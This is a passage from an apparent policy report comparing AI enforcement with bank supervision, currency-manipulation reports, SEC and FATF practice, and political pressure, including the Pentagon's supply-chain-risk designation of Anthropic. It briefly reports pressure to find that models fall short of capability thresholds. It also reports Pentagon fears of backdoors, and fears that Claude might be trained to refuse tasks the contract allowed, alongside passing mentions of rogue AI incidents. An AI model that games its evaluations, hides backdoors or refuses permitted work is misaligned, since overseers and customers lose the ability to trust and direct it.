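### Narrowing examiners' discretion

Two of the three federal bank regulators have restricted when examiners may act, although the lesson right after the failure seemed to be that examiners should escalate sooner. The law firm DLA Piper (2023) had warned banks to expect less time to fix problems before a private finding became an enforcement action.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) proposed the change in October 2025. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) dates the final rule to 27 August, and the rule took effect on 2 November. The Federal Reserve did not join but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

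The final rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), defines an "unsafe or unsound practice", a legal ground for many formal orders against banks. The practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also either have already materially harmed the bank's finances or, if it continues, be likely to materially harm them or create a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. The agencies declined to attach a percentage to "likely", but they said a mere possibility was not enough, whereas the 1966 standard that courts have often used referred to the "possible consequences" of a practice.

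For private findings, the October 2025 proposal set a somewhat lower bar. Examiners could issue a matter requiring attention if they could reasonably expect material financial harm under current or foreseeable conditions, or if the bank had actually violated a banking law. They could still make suggestions about anything else, but could not treat those suggestions as findings.

Supporters argued that too many findings concerned paperwork and other non-financial matters, and that bank staff were spending more and more time satisfying examiners. Their stronger argument was that examiners who impose requirements privately, one bank at a time, can end up making policy without the public debate that a regulation would need. Clear standards also give a bank a basis for appeal.

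Opponents replied that once harm is likely, it is often too late to prevent it. They also warned that the test would keep examiners from addressing dangers that are improbable but severe. Some proposed letting examiners act on "reasonably foreseeable" harm, or on harm that would follow under plausible stress. Others said that weak policies and procedures are often an early sign of financial trouble, but the agencies said this did not match their experience.

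The agencies cited the bank failures of March 2023 as a reason to focus on material financial risks. The long list of technology findings at Silicon Valley Bank gives them some support, but the bank's interest rate risk also supports their opponents. In 2020, with rates close to zero, an examiner would have struggled to show that serious harm was likely, although it was easy to see what would happen if rates rose a lot. The proposed test for private findings might have covered that risk, but the final test for an unsafe practice probably would not have covered it until losses were already building.

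Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the FDIC is abolishing two older types of finding and will convert or close those still outstanding. It is too early to say how much, if at all, the rule will change how examiners work.

A similar test would work badly for frontier AI. The AI Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, many of which are unlikely in any given year, and a provider that never made the assessment has broken the law whether or not harm was likely. The Commission could still use the likelihood of harm to decide which breaches to pursue first, but it would be a mistake to make it a condition for acting.

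### What could trigger action against an AI developer

Regulators have no agreed numerical measure of how safe a frontier developer is. Training computation is easy to count, but it is more like a bank's total assets than its capital. It helps determine which rules apply, but is weak evidence of whether the company is managing its risks. Size thresholds can also leave a gap in oversight. Silicon Valley Bank passed $100 billion in assets in 2021, but because of transition periods, its first supervisory stress test would not have taken place until 2024. The AI Act's grace period for older models leaves a comparable gap.

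The capability levels in companies' safety frameworks look more promising, since they aim to measure danger directly. But companies mostly test their own models, and Holden Karnofsky has described pressure at Anthropic to find that a model falls short of a threshold. Automatically opening a formal case when a model reaches one would add to that pressure. Banks face a similar temptation. In April 2022, Silicon Valley Bank responded to a breach of its own limit on interest rate risk by changing the assumptions in its model instead of reducing the risk.

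If reported incidents were the trigger, the developers that read their logs most carefully would face proceedings first. Reporting deadlines have the same weakness. An automatic review after a serious incident would be safer than an automatic finding of breach, as long as regulators could also review companies that failed to look for incidents.

Procedural failures, such as a missing training-data summary or a late answer to a request, are much better suited to fixed triggers because they leave little to interpret. A regulator could announce that it will open proceedings if a company misses a second deadline or leaves a serious defect unrepaired for a set number of months. Such a rule would stop a known problem from sitting in a private file, as several did in San Francisco, though it would not help the regulator judge whether a model is dangerous.

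Regulators would still need people able to judge the harder questions. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had approval for a 20-person team for that one bank, and had filled 15 of the posts by the end of 2022. The AI Office's safety team has 38 people to cover all the most capable models on the EU market. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff for the office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

### Cooperation or early use of powers

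The AI Office prefers "technical compliance dialogues", which resemble the private stage of bank supervision. The European Commission expected these talks to continue and, if anything, intensify after its enforcement powers began in August 2026. An official told Soares that the office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

The office has good reasons to start with talks. The law is new, some of its terms are unclear, and the office is still learning how developers work. The talks have also given it some information early, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's private briefings about the July hacks.

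But cooperation was limited while the office lacked the power to compel anyone. In March 2026 an official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming, while larger ones had hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The larger providers were also reluctant to publish the training-data summary, which the law already required.

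In July 2026, shortly before the powers took effect, researchers and civil society groups sent a letter urging the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the system's credibility depends on the Commission imposing penalties in appropriate cases. Touzet, whose organisation was among those behind the letter, said the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years. She wanted the Commission to act on risks such as cyberattacks without waiting for a major incident, and not to neglect biological risks or loss of control because nothing visible had happened yet. Wilson Sonsini notes that the European Data Protection Board and the EU's fundamental rights agency have also called for strong enforcement.

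The groups' case is strongest on timing. A company will take private advice more seriously if it has seen the regulator go beyond advice, and examiners in San Francisco found that a long period of leniency made it harder to justify being firm later. The groups' case for early fines is weaker, because the Commission would have to prove fault under a law that no court has yet interpreted. Losing its first case over the research exemption could set enforcement back more than a few more months of dialogue would.

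The plan to open proceedings, reported by Bloomberg, came about four months after the Commission's powers began. The San Francisco examiners took longer, but some campaigners wanted the Commission to move sooner. The November open letter from Pour Demain and other groups, summarised by Uuk, also asked the EU to follow its information requests with "the full escalation ladder", from model evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

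The Commission's published explanation of its approach gives no test for when dialogue has failed and no time limit. The office could keep its cooperative approach and still set a deadline, at the start of each dialogue, for the company to fix the problem or face a formal step. An official who wanted to wait longer would then have to explain why, much as a bank regulator must when it keeps a critically undercapitalised bank open.

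## How reporting schedules affect findings

A fixed reporting date can stop a regulator from delaying a decision indefinitely, but it can also change what the regulator decides. The best evidence comes from three bodies outside AI that report on public schedules. The US Treasury reports on currency manipulation twice a year, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) publishes its enforcement totals once a year. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, updates its lists of countries with deficient controls at three meetings a year.

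### The Treasury's two tests for currency manipulation

A country can make its exports cheaper by holding down the value of its currency, usually by buying foreign currency. Two American laws require the Treasury to look for this, and they use different tests.

The Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988 requires the Treasury to consider twice a year whether any country manipulates its exchange rate against the dollar for the purpose of preventing "effective balance of payments adjustments" or gaining an unfair advantage in trade. A country that buys foreign currency for another reason, such as fighting deflation, does not meet the test. The Treasury can weigh almost any relevant factor, including capital controls, currency reserves and monetary policy.

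The Trade Facilitation and Trade Enforcement Act of 2015 added three numerical criteria but left the Treasury to set the thresholds. The US Treasury's *Macroeconomic and Foreign Exchange Policies of Major Trading Partners* (2026), published on 23 July, applies these to the country's 20 largest trading partners:

- a surplus of at least $15 billion in trade in goods and services with the United States
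- a current account surplus (roughly, the surplus on trade and investment income with the whole world) of at least 3% of GDP
- net purchases of foreign currency in at least 8 of 12 months, adding up to at least 2% of GDP

An economy that meets two criteria goes on a monitoring list and stays there for at least two reports, so that one good period does not remove it. Meeting all three leads to "enhanced analysis". The label "currency manipulator" comes from the 1988 law's test, and a country can meet either law's standard without meeting the other's.

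The label has fairly mild legal effects. Under the 1988 Act, the Treasury must open negotiations with a manipulator that runs large surpluses, unless talks would seriously harm American interests. Under the 2015 Act, a country that meets all three criteria and has not changed its policies after a year of talks can lose access to US government contracts and development finance, though the president can waive this. Neither law imposes tariffs. The Treasury threatened them in its January 2026 report but dropped the threat in July, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Treasury Report Drops Threat of Tariffs for Unfair Currency Practices*.

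### Decisions late, early and reversed

In early 2010, many members of Congress wanted the Treasury to name China a currency manipulator in its report due on 15 April. China had held its currency almost fixed against the dollar since 2008. On 3 April, Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner postponed the report, arguing that international meetings over the next three months were a better way to make progress. China announced on 19 June that it would let its currency move more freely, and the Treasury's report of 8 July did not name it a manipulator. The delay may have helped, because a public accusation in April could have made it harder for China's leaders to give way, though they might have done the same anyway.

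Nine years later, the Treasury designated China a currency manipulator between reports. It did so under the 1988 Act on 5 August 2019, the day China's currency fell past seven to the dollar for the first time in more than a decade. President Trump had announced new tariffs on Chinese goods days earlier. The Treasury's May report had found that China met only one of the three numerical criteria. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), in an annual review published the same week as the designation, judged that the currency had been broadly in line with economic fundamentals in 2018.

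The next regular report was due that autumn but came out on 13 January 2020, two days before the United States and China signed a trade deal. China still met only one criterion, and the Treasury withdrew the designation, citing China's promise in the deal not to devalue its currency for competitive advantage.

In December 2020, the Treasury found that Switzerland and Vietnam met all three criteria, under the thresholds of the time, and designated both as currency manipulators. The Swiss central bank replied that it was buying foreign currency to keep a strong franc from pushing down prices. In April 2021, under a new administration, the Treasury found that both countries still met all three criteria, as did Taiwan, but it designated none of them, finding too little evidence of manipulation under the 1988 Act.

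| Decision | Numerical criteria met | Designated a manipulator? |
|---|---|---|
| China, August 2019 | One, in the latest report | Yes |
| China, January 2020 | One | No |
| Switzerland and Vietnam, December 2020 | Three | Yes |
| Switzerland and Vietnam, April 2021 | Three | No |

These mismatches are not necessarily improper, since the purpose test is meant to cover what the numerical criteria don't. But in both cases the label changed within six months while the number of criteria met stayed the same. The trade talks explain the Chinese decisions better than the criteria do, and a change of government came between the two decisions on Switzerland and Vietnam.

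### The July 2026 report

The reports normally come in April and October but can still be delayed depending on circumstances, according to IIMA (2026), a Japanese research institute. The law requires a report twice a year, but Congress waited almost eight months for the one released in late January 2026, which followed one from June 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US adds Thailand to currency watchlist but finds no manipulators* (2026).

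The July report covers 2025 and names no manipulator. The monitoring list has the same ten economies as in January. Three of them, Thailand, Singapore and Switzerland, now meet only one criterion and will leave the list if they meet fewer than two in the next report.

Thailand shows how much can depend on where the thresholds are. Its trade surplus with the United States was $72 billion, far above the limit. Its current account surplus was 2.8% of GDP, against a threshold of 3%, and its currency purchases, made in at least 8 of the 12 months, came to 1.8%, against a threshold of 2%. If those two figures had been slightly higher, Thailand would have met all three criteria instead of being a candidate for removal. The Treasury has some discretion, because it says smaller or less frequent purchases might also count, depending on the circumstances.

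China's result depends more on the choice of data. China does not publish its interventions, so Treasury staff estimate them from two sources. One suggests that China sold foreign currency worth 0.5% of its GDP, and the other that it persistently bought foreign currency worth 1.7%. Neither figure reaches the threshold, but China met the other two criteria. Bloomberg's *US Treasury Calls Out China for Lack of Transparency on Yuan* reported that two senators, a Republican and a Democrat, had asked in June for a "formal finding of manipulation". The Treasury declined, but said that China's secrecy would not prevent a designation in future.

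One advantage of the Treasury's reporting schedule is that critics can dispute a decision not to act. Each report has to state a conclusion on every major trading partner, including those the Treasury decides not to designate, and it publishes the figures. When an attorney general's office will neither confirm nor deny that it is investigating an AI developer, critics have no comparable conclusion or figures to dispute.

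### The SEC's September spike

The SEC's fiscal year ends on 30 September. The agency reports its case totals to Congress and uses them to justify its budget, so it has a reason to finish the year with a high number. In *The SEC's September Spike* (2023), Donelson, Kubic and Toynbee used more than 13,000 enforcement actions from fiscal years 2000 to 2020 to test whether this incentive affects enforcement.

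Kubic and Toynbee found that the SEC files about twice as many cases in September as in an average month. Filings peak in the last week of the month, according to *Securities Watchdogs Bark More, Bite Less*, a summary from their business school, Texas McCombs. Staff bring some cases forward from October, but this explains only part of the increase.

September cases also differ from those filed in other months. Dunshee (2023), in *SEC Enforcement's "September Spike"*, quotes the study's finding that they are about 11% less likely to include a fraud allegation. They are also more likely to name only companies as defendants and to mention that the defendant cooperated. In an earlier version of the study, which the researchers summarised in *The SEC's September Enforcement Spike* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), the SEC settled 71.3% of its September cases at the time of filing, compared with 65.7%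 in other months. The differences in the type of case appeared only in years with a large spike.

Defendants who settle in September also pay less. The study estimates the discount at about $132,000, compared with an average sanction of $270,000, and finds that large sanctions are less likely. Part of the discount could be due to smaller cases rather than softer bargaining, and the researchers cannot observe what the same defendant would have paid in March.

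The evidence for a target effect is fairly strong, though the exact size of the discount is less certain. The spike is larger when the year's total is behind the previous year's and smaller in a new chair's first year, and SEC lawyers told the researchers that the agency uses the previous year's total as a benchmark. Defence lawyers know about the pattern too, and some call it the "September sale". Baker McKenzie's *Navigating Regulatory Tides* points out that recommendations also pile up as the year ends because the SEC's commissioners must approve every case, but a backlog would not explain why the size of the spike varies in these ways.

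The September rush of cases moved earlier in fiscal year 2025, when the SEC's leadership changed. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Enforcement Activity* (2025) counted 35 cases against public companies and their subsidiaries in September 2024 and one in September 2025. The SEC had brought 52 of fiscal year 2025's 56 such cases before its chair, Gary Gensler, stepped down on 20 January 2025. In a statement carried by CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the SEC's new leadership later criticised an "unprecedented rush" before the presidential inauguration. The new leadership had an interest in making its predecessors look bad, but the counts support the description. Staff who expected the next chair to drop their cases had a stronger reason to finish before the inauguration than before the end of the fiscal year.

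The spike returned in 2026, even though the new chairman, Paul Atkins, had played down case counts as a measure of success. Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) puts September's share at 28%, or 99 of the SEC's 348 actions. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Actions Drop to Estimated 308 in Fiscal 2026* (2026) reports that the consulting firm Brattle also counted 99 but estimated only 308 actions for the year, which makes the share 32%. Both shares are well above the study's long-run average of about 17%, but a government shutdown had held back filings at the start of the year, which makes September look busier by comparison.

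Kubic had suggested that the September spike might shrink after a 2024 Supreme Court decision gave defendants the right to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties for fraud. The agency can no longer count on quick wins before its own judges in those cases. But settled cases need no trial, so the SEC can still settle cases in-house, which is the easiest way to raise its September total. Cornerstone Research found that in fiscal 2025, every penalty from an in-house proceeding in its sample came from a settlement reached on the day of filing.

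### The Financial Action Task Force's lists

The G7 founded the FATF in 1989. It cannot fine anyone, and its main tool is publicity. Countries on its grey list have serious weaknesses in their defences against money laundering and have agreed to fix them. Countries on its black list present a higher risk, and the FATF asks its members to take stronger precautions against them. As of October 2026, the black list consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

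The FATF's grey-listing process starts with an evaluation of a country by experts from other countries. Under FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, poor enough results lead to a formal review. These include 20 or more ratings of "non-compliant" or "partially compliant" on the FATF's 40 recommendations, or low effectiveness ratings on at least 6 of 11 outcomes. The country then has a one-year observation period to improve. If it does not improve enough, it agrees an action plan with the FATF and goes on the grey list at one of the FATF's meetings, usually held in February, June and October.

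To leave the FATF's list of monitored jurisdictions, a country must complete its plan, have a successful visit from inspectors and get a consensus decision at a meeting, according to FIA (2025), Uganda's financial intelligence authority. In June 2026, Bulgaria and Côte d'Ivoire had substantially completed their plans, but the next meeting was not until late October, according to Rosemont's *FATF update on the list of monitored jurisdictions* (2026). Inspectors used the wait to check that the reforms were real, and the FATF removed both countries at that meeting, along with Monaco and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A country that misses one meeting stays on the list for about four more months.

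The FATF's dates are firmer than the Treasury's, but its decisions are still negotiable. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper, notes that countries can dispute their ratings and that the FATF can extend its deadlines. According to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026), in October 2026 the FATF gave Vietnam until February 2027 to show tangible improvements, after which it would "consider next steps". That wording doesn't commit the FATF to any particular outcome.

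### What a public listing costs

Many banks and investors pull back from a grey-listed country to limit their risk, even though grey-listing does not require banks to apply extra checks to every customer from that country. Kida and Paetzold estimated the effect using quarterly data on emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017.

The difficulty is that a badly run country may lose foreign investment and also end up on the list, without the listing having caused the loss. The researchers had 2,842 possible control variables, far too many for an ordinary regression. They used a method called the lasso, which chooses coefficients βⱼ to minimise the average squared prediction error plus a penalty, λ∑|βⱼ|. The penalty pushes the coefficients of unhelpful variables to zero, and a larger λ removes more of them. They applied it in three steps:

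1. Select the variables that best predict capital inflows.
2. Select the variables that best predict grey-listing.
3. Run an ordinary regression of inflows on grey-listing, controlling for every variable selected in either step.

The second step matters because a variable that only weakly predicts inflows can still distort the result if it is closely tied to listing.

Grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an estimated 7.6% of GDP, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.6% to 10.5%. This is a share of quarterly GDP, so one quarter's loss equals a little under 2% of a year's output. The estimate compares inflows from three quarters before the announcement through three quarters after it with inflows at other times. With a window of one quarter on each side, it falls to 4.8%. Listings make up only about 0.7% of the observations, and the method cannot control for causes that none of the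 variables capture.

In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a newer working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) estimate a much smaller fall in inflows, of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. They try to isolate the added effect of publication after banks have already adjusted during the evaluation, so some of the gap between the two estimates comes from their narrower question. Their figure is probably the better guide to the announcement's own effect, while the IMF's may capture more of the whole episode. They also find that only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows return after a country leaves the list. A public label can therefore do damage before a formal decision and for some time after the problem is fixed.

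### What this suggests for AI calendars

No one has tested these effects on AI regulators, so the lessons for the frontier AI laws are inferences from finance and trade.

Under California's SB 53, developers send Cal OES quarterly summaries of risk from internal use of their models. The law doesn't require Cal OES to reach any conclusion about the summaries, so the agency has no deadline to meet. Cal OES could reduce this problem by recording, after each round, whether it had asked questions or referred anything to the Attorney General. A developer could also start a risky internal project the day after sending one summary and not mention it until the next. That problem is harder to fix without a duty to report major changes as they happen.

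SB 53 also requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. Because the law took effect on 1 January 2026, many of the first reviews should be due around the start of 2027. A company may find it convenient to drop a demanding promise during a routine review, since a change made then will attract less suspicion than one made just after an incident. The company would still have to publish and justify the change, but a regulator should compare the old and new versions itself. The regulator could also borrow the Treasury's two-report rule and keep monitoring a company that has fixed a problem until the fix has lasted through a second review.

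California's first public summary of critical safety incidents is due in 2027, and it may contain very little. State officials have said that the July hack of Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold, so the summary might omit the most serious known incident of 2026. Legislators could easily mistake a low total for evidence that the models are safe. Cal OES does not bring cases itself, so it has less reason than the SEC to aim for a numerical target. Because the summary will be anonymised, it should not expose individual companies to the market reaction that follows a grey-listing.

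Annual audits begin in Illinois in 2028. If most developers follow the calendar year, their audit reports will reach officials at about the same time. The SEC's experience suggests that a busy office facing a deadline will favour simple cases, which here would mean missing documents rather than poor risk assessments. Staggering the audits would spread the work. Auditors should also draw their samples from the whole year, because a company that knows the date of an inspection can make itself look more compliant beforehand, as some American banks seem to have done before federal examinations.

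The European Commission has no fixed date for deciding its first cases, but it has to request staff in an annual budget. If it starts justifying those requests by the number of fines, it will face much the same temptation as the SEC. A case about a missing training-data summary would add as much to the total as a case about loss of control, for far less work. Reporting the two kinds of case separately, along with how long each case has been open, would make it easier to see whether the Commission was avoiding the hard ones.

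## Political pressure on enforcement

Elected politicians have a legitimate say in how regulators work. They write the laws and approve the budgets, and a new government can reasonably tell an agency to spend more time on cyberattacks and less on missing paperwork. Interference begins when someone with power over the regulator tries to decide one company's case for reasons unrelated to whether it broke the law.

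It is often unclear whether political pressure on enforcement is legitimate. A trade official who asks a regulator to delay a fine by a few weeks is treating the fine as something to bargain with, without disputing the evidence. It helps to ask whether the same request would be made for any company in the same position, and whether the person making it would be willing to publish it.

Political pressure can suppress enforcement or encourage it. In 2026 the Trump administration opposed state laws that bind every large AI developer, and it also took two severe measures against one developer, Anthropic.

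### What studies of American banks have measured

The best measurements again come from bank supervision. *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (Lambert, 2019) found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to start an enforcement action against American banks that lobbied than against those that did not.

Banks that lobby differ from other banks in many ways, and a bank may hire lobbyists because it already expects trouble with regulators. Lambert therefore used instrumental variables, a method that relies on a factor that makes a bank more likely to lobby but has no other connection to how regulators treat it. He still found the same result, though nobody can fully test whether the factor has no other connection.

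Lambert doubts that lobbying was just a harmless way to give regulators useful information about sound banks, because the banks that lobbied were riskier and performed worse than the others. The study cannot show how the lobbying influenced regulators. A politician may have called the regulator, or examiners may have become cautious without anyone asking them to.

Liu and Ngo (2014), in *Elections, Political Competition and Bank Failure*, studied bank failures around elections for governor, which states hold on fixed schedules regardless of banks' troubles. They found that a bank was about 45% less likely to fail in the year before an election. The drop was about twice as large where the governor's party also controlled both houses of the state legislature.

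This design gives fairly strong evidence that elections affect the timing of bank failures. It gives weaker evidence about who caused the delay, since a regulator could have postponed a closure or someone could have helped the bank survive a little longer. A bank failure is also different from a finding that a bank broke the law.

Nobody could repeat either study on frontier AI, because there are only a few developers and no non-compliance findings yet. Outsiders will have to judge individual cases from documents and timing, and neither will usually establish whether political pressure affected the decision.

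### Digital fines and trade talks

The clearest European example is the European Commission's fine against Google over its advertising technology. Reuters reported on 1 September 2025 that the Commission had held back the fine after the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected to it. The EU was waiting for the United States to cut tariffs on European cars. The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion on 5 September, and President Trump threatened a trade investigation in response.

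The delay was short and the fine was large, so the pressure seems to have had little effect on the result, though outsiders cannot tell whether it changed the size of the fine. Still, a commissioner with no responsibility for competition cases was able to delay one after officials had prepared the decision.

In July 2026, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. The Commission's powers over AI model providers took effect days later. Anyone deciding an AI Act case against an American developer therefore knows that a fine could prompt a US response against unrelated European industries.

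Proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would soon test whether political pressure affects enforcement. Bloomberg reported that such proceedings could raise tensions with the United States. Opening them in January rather than December would be poor evidence of interference, because the companies reportedly replied to the Commission's questions only in late November. An unexplained delay of several months would be more suspicious, especially if it coincided with a trade negotiation.

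American pressure could also make the Commission more severe. Campaigners have argued that the AI Act's credibility depends on penalties, and a Commission that dropped a case after a threat from Trump would look weak. Officials might therefore keep a doubtful case going to prove their independence, which would be unfair to the company.

Trade consequences have no bearing on whether a developer assessed its model's risks, though they are a legitimate concern for the Commission as a whole, which negotiates for the EU. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider factors such as the gravity and duration of a breach when it sets a fine, and does not list the risk of foreign retaliation among them.

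### Washington and the states

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. The order required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered too burdensome. It also put some states' federal broadband funding at risk.

Trump's executive order was public and applied to many laws at once, so it looks more like political direction than interference in a case. But a president cannot repeal a state law, though Congress can override one and a court can strike one down. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, supported a national standard but called it "absurd" for the federal government to pass no rules while telling states not to pass any either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*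 (2026).

Colorado is the main example of a state retreating. Its law covered automated decisions in areas such as hiring and housing, and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in federal court. On 27 April 2026, a magistrate judge barred the state from taking enforcement action over alleged violations until the court had ruled on xAI's request for an injunction. The governor signed a much narrower law on 14 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026). It is hard to know how much federal pressure contributed to the change, because a state working group had proposed the new language in March, before the judge's order.

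Despite the political pressure, California's frontier AI law stayed in force, New York completed its own, and Illinois added mandatory audits. Governor Newsom also signed two more bills on AI safeguards and an order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The threat of litigation did not stop state legislators, though it may have made them more cautious.

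On 29 September 2026, leaders from OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed a voluntary accord with Trump, which the White House offered as an alternative to binding rules. They promised "robust internal controls". CBS News describes the accord as a "joint commitment" and a "statement of principles". No regulator could make a non-compliance finding solely because a signatory broke it. Breaking a public promise might help to prove a consumer protection case, but "robust" is vague, so a company could easily dispute that it had done so.

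The Federal Trade Commission confirmed its inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and others the next day. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called this the first major American regulatory action since the reports of rogue AI incidents. The FTC had already opened the inquiry in the summer, so there is little support for reading the timing as a sign that the agency had rejected the accord or that the White House was using the inquiry as leverage. Still, signing the accord did not spare these companies federal scrutiny.

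### Attorneys general in an election year

State attorneys general have their own political incentives. Voters elect them in most states, and the posts in California, New York, Illinois and Florida were all on the ballot in November 2026. Suing an unpopular technology company can win them attention with little political risk.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. He alleges that the company launched ChatGPT deceptively and ignored safety warnings, and he seeks to hold Altman personally liable. Faegre Drinker reports that Uthmeier called the case the first state-led suit against OpenAI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and then issued a subpoena, but did not sue until 16 November, 13 days after the election.

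The timing is weak evidence of whether the lawsuit was politically motivated. Bonta's announcements before the vote brought publicity, but the July hack of Hugging Face was also an obvious reason to investigate. Waiting until after the election to sue is some evidence that the suit was not timed to win votes, although the office may have needed that time to read OpenAI's documents. A politically convenient lawsuit can still be correct, and the judge will decide this one on the evidence.

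The interest also came from both parties. Uthmeier is a Republican and Bonta a Democrat, and in September Bonta joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general who urged Congress to regulate large AI models. This makes a purely partisan explanation less likely, though suing AI companies may still appeal to politicians of both parties.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began as a contract negotiation. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

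On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree and said he would otherwise designate it a supply chain risk. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California points out in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that using the act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

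Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology and called the company a "radical left, woke company". About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The formal determination followed on 3 March. It was the first such designation against an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

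The Pentagon relied on two laws, neither of which requires the supplier to have broken a legal duty. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems, and defines the risk as an "adversary" sabotaging or subverting a system. Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, set out the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also objected to Anthropic's contract terms, to its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and to an executive's questions about how the military had used Claude in an operation. These complaints concern risk and conduct in a negotiation,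 not a breach of the law or of Anthropic's existing contract.

Anthropic replied that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts and could not change or shut down a model after delivery. It also said it had told the Pentagon it did not object to the use in question. The government offered no evidence to rebut the account of how Claude worked.

Reliability is a better argument for the Pentagon than backdoors. The military needs to know that a tool will work when an officer gives a lawful order, and a supplier that reserves some decisions for itself makes this less certain. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, makes a similar argument, while accepting that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But the Pentagon could have dealt with this problem by choosing another supplier, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered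 to help it switch.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because each law has its own route to judicial review. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation on 26 March and ruled against the government on most claims on 27 August.

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* quotes her finding that the risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology, which the company could have "readily dispelled". She also found that Anthropic did not fit section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk, and that the law gave Hegseth no power to order contractors to boycott it.

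The government's conduct weakened its case. The Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting and identified no supply chain risk before March. The day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about new contract language and wrote, "we are very close here". In April, the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, the company's model for cybersecurity.

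The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on section 4713. In April it declined to suspend the designation while it heard the case, after weighing the financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing military technology during an active conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but held that the law's application depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions",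 Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reported.

The rulings conflict less than they appear to. They interpret different laws, and the Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in California. They also address somewhat different risks. Lin relied on evidence that Anthropic cannot access or alter a model after delivery, while Katsas was concerned about restrictions that the company trains into a model before delivery. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, which should reveal many such restrictions but perhaps not all.

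For now, Anthropic has won under one law but remains excluded from covered defence work under the other. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises contractors to keep treating the section 4713 restrictions as active and warns that the government could use the same power against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with what an agency wants. A developer that writes firm limits into its safety policy may therefore satisfy one regulator but lose another part of the government as a customer.

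On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed several pro-executive rulings by smaller panels.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

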